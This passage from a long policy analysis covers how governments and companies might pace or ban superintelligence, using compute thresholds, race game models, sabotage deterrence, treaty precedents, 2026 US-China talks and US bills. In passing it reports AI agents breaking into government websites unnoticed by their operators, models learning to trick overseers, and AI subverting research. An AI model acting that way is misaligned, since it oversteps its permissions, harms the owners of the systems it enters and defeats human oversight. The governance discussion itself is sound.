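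Capability tests, on which OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds depend, measure something more closely related to the danger. However, developers can test a model only after at least partly training it, and by then copies exist. A low score may also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Barnett thinks the field still can't reliably translate test scores into levels of risk. Testing at intervals during training would give earlier warning, but it would not solve the problem of translating scores into risk.

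Measuring how much AI research is automated could reveal that AI was beginning to improve itself, even if nobody was training an unusually large model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest more than a dozen measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes on equipment instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the research. They say no single measure is enough. For example, if a company let AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while people found more faults in AI's work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

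This kind of trigger is the least developed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already report some such figures, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. If a law set such a level, companies would have reason to overstate how much of the work humans did. A researcher who approved forty AI-designed experiments in one morning might be recorded as having directed them all. Outside auditors would need to see how the work was done, not just the totals.

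A sensible law would use how much computing power companies use to decide which ones to inspect, then impose a limit if tests showed dangerous results or too much research was automated. Lawmakers wouldn't have to agree in advance on exactly where superintelligence begins, but regulators would still need authority to act on uncertain evidence.

### What governments could enforce now

If the governments with most of the world's AI chips agreed today to ban training runs above 10^27 operations, they could probably enforce the ban at known data centres within a year or two, using registries, reports and resident inspectors. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes export checks that could be in place in about a year. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could have those chips turned off, though the owners would also lose any legitimate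 work running on them.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 operations. But if the compute needed fell threefold a year, the site could produce an equally capable model in one year if it started about two years from now. A site with 1,000 chips could do the same if it started in about four years. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, those waits would shrink to about six months and thirteen months. Restrictions on research could lengthen the waits, while faster chips or an openly released model to build on could shorten them. A ban of this kind might therefore work for a few years, perhaps much less, and it could not guarantee that a determined government had no secret project.

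Limits on AI may become harder to enforce as AI needs less hardware, so governments have good reason to prepare early, even if they don't yet want a limit. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends a ban. It argues that enforcement need not be very invasive while frontier AI takes so many chips and so much power, but accepts that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if progress continues. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips and funding better monitoring technology now, because the cost is fairly small and nobody will know in advance when it will be too late.

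Even a perfectly enforced training limit would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies and ministries could keep handing decisions to the models they already had.

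## How could rival states hold each other back?

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if governments have accepted it, and a government may refuse because it expects a rival to cheat. That fear has some basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

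### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice. The payoffs here are invented. Each state gets 5 if both hold back. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets −5, so if both race and are equally likely to win, each gets 2.5 on average. Racing may also lead to loss of control, which would lower each state's payoff by 50. Assume for now that the chance of this, *p*, is the same whether one state races or both do.

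If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when

10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* > 5

which is true as long as *p* is below one twelfth, or about 8%. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when

2.5 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* > −5 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p*

which is true at any risk short of certainty.

Below 8%, each state therefore does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both held back. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and promises won't solve it because each side profits from breaking its word. Above 8%, a state that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should do the same when

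*q* > 7.5 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (2.5 + 52.5 × *p*)

| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | How sure of the rival a state must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 7 | −7.25 | −0.1 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | −9.5 | −2.75 | 87% |
| 20% | 5 | −2 | −14 | −8 | 46% |
| 50% | 5 | −20 | −27.5 | −23.75 | 13% |

AI researchers' median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment would put the two states just above the dividing line, where they need a great deal of trust. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%, they would race. Neither figure was an estimate of the risk from a race between states, so the comparison shows only how much the outcome depends on what leaders believe.

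Whether states race also depends on what they think victory is worth. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins," using "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. If winning were worth 30 instead of 10, racing would remain the best choice until the risk reached 31%.

Warnings about how terrible the disaster would be have a limited effect. If each state stood to lose 500 instead of 50 from a loss of control, the dividing line would fall from 8% to about 1%. But a state whose rival was already racing would still do better to race, because in this example holding back wouldn't make the disaster any less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which fear of coming second makes players race however large the shared catastrophe is.

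That result would change if a second racer added to the danger. Suppose each project had an independent chance *p* of going wrong, so that the probability of at least one of two projects failing was 1 − (1 − *p*)². Once *p* exceeded one seventh, or about 14%, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and this is one way that could happen. A government's scientific advisers would therefore need to tell it both how dangerous superintelligence is and how much its own programme adds to the danger.

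### Rivals, enmity and information

Hurried developers may also take fewer precautions, which the two-state game leaves out because it treats the danger as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

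The table applies their formulas to a case in which the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

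Less enmity between teams always makes a disaster less likely, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals' progress increases the danger. A leading team that knows the second team is close behind has a reason to drop precautions it might otherwise have taken. This seems to count against treaties, which depend on countries finding out what others are doing.

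But their teams choose only once and can't respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rivals who keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. They mainly have companies in mind, but note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Progress raises each rival's profits, but also the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. If a little more progress would raise a rival's profits at a rate of 6% a year while the danger was 4% a year, that rival would carry on. If the danger rose to 7%, it would want to stop, provided the other stopped too.

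If each rival can immediately see when the other stops, both will stop, because whoever stops first knows the other will follow. If detection is too slow, the race can continue until disaster strikes. Trust also matters, because either side may suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. The race always ends in disaster when trust is very low, but two rational rivals almost always stop when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse by tempting each side to wait for the other to stop first.

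The two papers are compatible because they deal with different kinds of information. Governments can become more reckless when they know who is ahead, but it is safer for each to stop if it knows the other has stopped. Inspectors should therefore tell each government whether the other has kept to the limits, but reveal as little as possible about how good the other's models are.

### Agreeing not to build it

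MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and could use only methods on an official list, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers could still use existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, such a cluster would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24.

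These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed maximum. The draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended. Better methods would gradually make the limits obsolete, so the draft also restricts some research. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do that research.

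The United States and China would lead an executive council that other countries could join. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines used to make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project. The restrictions could last for decades, until, for example, alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years.

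Inspections would give each state more confidence in the other, and sanctions would make racing alone less rewarding. The draft lists its own drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information and the end of America's technological lead. It also leaves most chips in place, so a state that withdrew could quickly start racing again. If the chips and factories were destroyed, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI. Fudenberg and Koh's rivals can't restart after stopping, and a treaty works best if it makes restarting nearly impossible.

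ControlAI, the campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first. Miotti wrote in Persuasion that America would then seek an international agreement. Its members would each enforce the same ban and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone outside it. His proposal there doesn't set a computing limit, so the ban might interfere less with ordinary AI than such a limit would, but it would depend on a workable definition of superintelligence.

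Holding back first is a gamble, because in the two-state game with a 10% risk, a state that holds back alone can expect a payoff of −9.5, compared with −2.75 if both race. An American ban would make sense if China was very likely to follow, or if the American programme was itself adding a lot to the danger. Miotti replies to pessimists that nobody expected much of nuclear non-proliferation either, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is encouraging, but fear of retaliation may explain it better than any treaty does.

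Rivals could instead build powerful AI together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams usually reduces the danger, and a single team would have no reason to skimp on safety. A shared international project would also remove the fear of losing to the other side. However, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a careful enough team can make its AI completely safe, and according to MIRI's draft, nobody yet knows how to do that. If a successful joint project gave each state a payoff of 7.5, it would be better than mutual restraint only if the chance of losing control were below about 4%.

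A shared AI project would resemble the United States' 1946 proposal for an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were in place, the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. A shared AI project would raise the same question of who gives up their own programme first, and it would create a very powerful institution that someone would have to keep in check.

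### Threatening sabotage

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every government would expect this, none would try to gain such an advantage. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack first.

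Sabotage can range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Suppose one state races while its rival holds back but is ready to sabotage the project, and successful sabotage would leave the racing state with nothing. Even if AI posed no danger, racing would be worth 10 multiplied by the chance that the project survived. If sabotage was more likely than not to succeed, that would come to less than 5, so the state would do better to hold back and keep its 5. The threat of sabotage can therefore prevent a race even when the risk of losing control is far below 8%, which makes this approach attractive if leaders don't believe warnings about that risk.

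*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that rival states may hold each other back by default, and lists some precedents. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, and the United States later used cyberattacks against North Korea's programme and, with Israel's help, Iran's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage rivals' programmes, but they are poor evidence that doing so brings stability. In each case one side attacked with little fear of the same in return, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. According to the paper, a stable stand-off would require each side to be able to see what the other was doing and stop it.

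Critics doubt that rival states could observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing progress would be harder than MAIM's supporters admit. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 supports this argument, since OpenAI didn't know for days what its own agents were doing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that deterrence works only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of development in time to prevent superintelligence. That might be possible for a huge training run, but it would be much harder if AI systems were improving their own methods inside a laboratory. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

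Deterrence could also lead to war, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which accepts that it would slow AI development on both sides. Cyberattacks may stop working as AI improves computer security, which would leave countries with only missiles to threaten each other. A government that mistook a rival's ordinary AI upgrade for a bid for supremacy might then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing.

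In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. This is a good point, because states can fear a rival without having a doctrine. It is a reason to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to keep lines of communication open. But it doesn't show that threats would keep the peace for long, and the countries making them would still need much of the monitoring that a treaty requires.

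### What earlier treaties achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 members. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The world has survived these exceptions, but according to MIRI's draft, nobody can be allowed to build an uncontrolled superintelligence even once. A superintelligence treaty would have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

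Much of the treaty's success also came from an unequal bargain. Five countries kept their weapons, and most others accepted this because they got something in return. An AI treaty run by the United States and China would probably need a similar offer, such as access to safe AI and the chips it runs on.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all biological weapons but doesn't provide for regular inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Russia didn't admit the cause until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the programme, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former sites in 1991. An assurance game fails in this way when neither side can check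 whether the other is complying. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect military and commercial secrets. AI companies would object to inspections for similar reasons.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three. Its members agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so staying out became expensive. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and members could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty each time. Every country eventually joined. When emissions of one banned chemical unexpectedly rose in the 2010s, scientists detected the rise through air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

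An AI agreement could copy several of the ozone treaty's features. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, share the benefits of permitted AI, and let a technical body adjust the limits as training becomes more efficient. But AI lacks the cheap substitutes that made the ozone treaty easier, and secret training runs can't be detected by measuring the atmosphere, as banned emissions can.

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies came to rely on it. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and MIRI's draft cites this as a precedent. But as in most earlier cases of restraint, governments gave up little, because few generals thought they needed such lasers to win a war.

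### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and by September the idea of pacing AI had reached the United Nations. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's account of that week at the UN. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address as secretary-general, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

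The next day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so it can't impose a limit that either of them opposes. Smaller countries have some influence through access to their markets. Aguirre wants every government to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. If enough governments with large markets did this together, the bans would work rather like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, though they wouldn't stop a company from developing a dangerous system in private.

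The United States and China have held talks about AI since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. China used that meeting to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the channel nor the next meeting, due by November, commits either country to slow down. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

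Some people have compared the channel to a Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. On the day of the Shenzhen summit in November, Veja still expected the details to be settled over the following days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

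Even so, a hotline could be very useful. OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government website as well as American ones. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack unless Washington explained quickly. The hotline would work only if the company had noticed what its agents were doing and told the American government.

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more ambitious plans for the talks. He suggested that they could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he also expected the two countries to share methods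 for testing advanced models before release. MIRI's draft similarly recommends starting with small steps that build confidence and adding limits later.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their unwritten understanding on military AI to CNBC. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

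The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than an earlier one between the two countries. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, but rests on one side's spoken account. Bessent's two phrases also set different standards. A drone that chose its own target would break a rule about "any" military decision but perhaps not one about "major" actions.

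Requiring a human to be involved may also achieve little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's plan is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and in September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Each side has reason to give its officers less time to think if it believes the other is doing the same.

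Washington's position on slowing AI is that America must stay ahead. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The administration has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

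Trump has left room for a deal with Xi. Frudd quotes him saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks are consistent with his attacks on "globalist regulation" if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. He also says America is far ahead, and a large lead makes restraint less appealing. In the two-state game, a state with an 80% chance of winning would prefer racing over mutual restraint whenever the risk of losing control was below 3.5%.

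Beijing sounds more willing to cooperate, but hasn't offered to slow down in any of these statements. It says AI should stay under human control and wants the UN to have a central role in governing it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He promotes openly released models as a way for developing countries to avoid depending on Western companies, and has proposed that the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, build a shared community around them. Sharing models this way would spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but would be hard to combine with a treaty to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands.

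Neither government has said publicly that it would slow down if the other did. Offering to do so would risk little, and in an assurance game the other side would learn a good deal from it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could make that offer and put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

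## What can national law do about competition between AI-driven firms?

Even if the US and China agreed to hold back, each would still have to restrain the companies competing within its borders. A law can do this because it binds all of them at once. As an invented example, suppose two developers equally share a market worth 100, and three extra months of testing cost a developer 2. If only one of them tests, it also loses 15 in sales to the rival that launches first, so it ends up with 33 and the rival with 65. If a law makes both test, each still pays 2 for testing but neither loses sales by launching later than the other, so each ends up with 48.

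Businesses have sometimes asked for legal limits that competition kept them from setting themselves. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a limit on children's working hours for this reason, and Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year. It helped that inspectors could count hours and that many of the competing firms were nearby. A similar law would be harder to apply to AI companies, because they have competitors abroad and much of what regulators would need to inspect happens on the companies' own computers.

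### Why promises are fragile

Dario Amodei long hoped that Anthropic could improve the industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone chooses Anthropic over a rival's job offer, Amodei asks them to tell the rival which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. Setting an example may well work for practices that cost little, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because companies that don't slow down gain customers from the one that does.

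In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". He now wants legislation as well as promises. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomes voluntary initiatives but argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its commitments. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise for a year, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 53% (0.9⁶). In practice, these chances would not be independent, because one company breaking its promise gives the others a reason to do the same.

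Within a day, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the call to slow down. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave the companies racing inside their laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

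### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

Companies could sign a contract to slow down together, so that none of them loses out by being cautious. In the United States this could break the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", they weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some agreements, including price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal "per se", and courts won't consider justifications for them. A promise by rivals to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output.

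A safety motive may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and engineers couldn't exempt themselves by claiming that it was dangerous. AI companies would be making much the same claim. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would be more sympathetic to companies that fund safety research together but each set their own timetable. Such an agreement would still leave the companies racing each other.

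Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce competition law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an exemption at once. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

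Lehane is probably right about companies talking to each other. In 2014 the two agencies announced that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI dangers. But it adds that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. A meeting would only partly reassure the companies, since private plaintiffs can also sue under the Sherman Act and claim three times their losses. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating in mid-November whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

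Legislation avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that waits when the law requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has also let competitors lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition, so the companies could jointly ask Congress for a speed limit that they might not be allowed to set themselves.

### A ban or a slower pace

Congress has two very different models to choose from. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November, which are an outline rather than a bill. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in most detail.

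| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could not do | Develop or deploy superintelligence, or AI with certain "precursor" abilities | Train or deploy a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities, once an agency has blocked it |
| Development in the meantime | Advanced AI stops until a new department has rules and a review process | Continues, but a much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve its successors |
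| What companies must submit | A plan before development, and a request for approval before public release | A risk assessment before training, internal use and release |
| Who checks | A cabinet-level department with a scientific advisory board | A government agency or licensed testers, plus independent evaluators inside each company |
| Penalties | The "corporate death penalty" for companies, up to 20 years in prison for individuals | An agency can stop training, internal use or release, and companies stay liable for harm caused by carelessness |
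| Other countries | Agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere | Tighter export controls on China, along with cooperation on safety |

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence in two ways, by performance across many tasks and by the ability to disempower humanity. Its scope also extends to "precursor" abilities, which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the AI's own functions. Employees of AI companies already warn that the newest models are learning to trick their overseers, so a strict reading could cover products now on sale. A new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar says the bill wouldn't stop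 all AI, but the sponsors' summary sets no compute threshold for "advanced" AI, so companies could not tell from it which projects would have to pause.

The ban and the pause would apply to every American developer, so they would do more than any other proposal to remove the disadvantage that cautious developers face against domestic rivals. Critics in the technology industry object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The objection has some merit, because a domestic ban doesn't bind Chinese companies. Casar answers that no other industry gets to choose its own level of risk.

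The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

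Amodei's principles would slow companies less, giving them fewer reasons to cheat. They would also cover work that never leaves the laboratory. A rule that applied only to public releases would leave a company free to use a dangerous model for its own research, which might extend its lead more than selling the model would. Evaluators inside companies would have roughly the same access as employees. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom American regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators could report what a company does with a new model, which is almost impossible to check from outside.

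Critics on the other side say that pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's reply to Amodei that "laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei is also asking for laws, so the dispute is about what they should forbid. His proposal makes sense only if companies can build superintelligence safely by taking more care. If they can't, a slower race still ends in disaster. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that more care is enough without arguing for it.

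OpenAI's statement, published the same day as Amodei's, would make progress past each capability threshold depend on adequate safeguards, much like his fifth principle. OpenAI adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. In September the company had asked for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. But that proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, which OpenAI wants to use for alignment work while keeping people involved in the self-improvement loop. A company could pursue both aims, but it would be constantly tempted to let the automated researcher work on capabilities too.

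### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's fourth principle is the only one that limits speed directly. He compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and each model helps to build the next. A wait of about three months lengthens the cycle to seven months, so the company produces about 1.7 generations a year instead of 3. This assumes that no work on the next model can happen during the wait. If the company spent two of the three months preparing data and computers it would have needed to prepare anyway, the cycle would take five months and the company would produce 2.4 generations a year.

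The wait has more effect as AI speeds up research, because it does not shrink when everything else does.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3.0 generations a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| One month | 12 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

With a 90-day wait, no company could complete more than about four generations a year, even if its AI designed a successor in an afternoon. The rule would slow today's development cycles only slightly but runaway self-improvement severely. Such a rule makes sense when people disagree about how close runaway self-improvement is, because it holds companies back less if the fear turns out to be exaggerated.

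Another weakness of the rule is that it counts generations, so a company could make a bigger leap each time. It would also apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, which gives companies a reason to divide one large improvement into several small ones. A company could also keep using its previous model for research while the new one waits. Regulators would need to measure improvement over a whole year rather than from one model to the next, and Amodei would let them extend the wait. The wait is also of little use unless somebody examines the new model and can act on what they find.

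Anthropic is testing a wait of 14 days, far shorter than the one it wants in law. Meanwhile, it will still use the model for safety and security research if it judges this safe. In the four-month example, the trial reduces progress by about a tenth. The company has also moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its protections aren't ready. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others will follow. These steps put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but their small size also supports Amodei's case for legislation, because a company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals most of a four-month cycle.

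### Who gains from a speed limit?

Before Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Investors don't seem to have minded the slowdown. The shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's essay according to the same newspaper, and about 9% according to CNBC, as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors may have thought a careful company would earn more trust, or they may have expected rules that suited the companies already in front.

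Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition among unregulated companies is dangerous, but he doesn't want the leader to set the pace. A general slowdown can favour the leader, depending on how the law is written. If a waiting period applied only to models that advanced the frontier, the leader would often have to wait while the second-placed company caught up. If it applied equally to every large developer, the leader would keep its lead. If expensive audits applied to small companies too, some of them might never compete.

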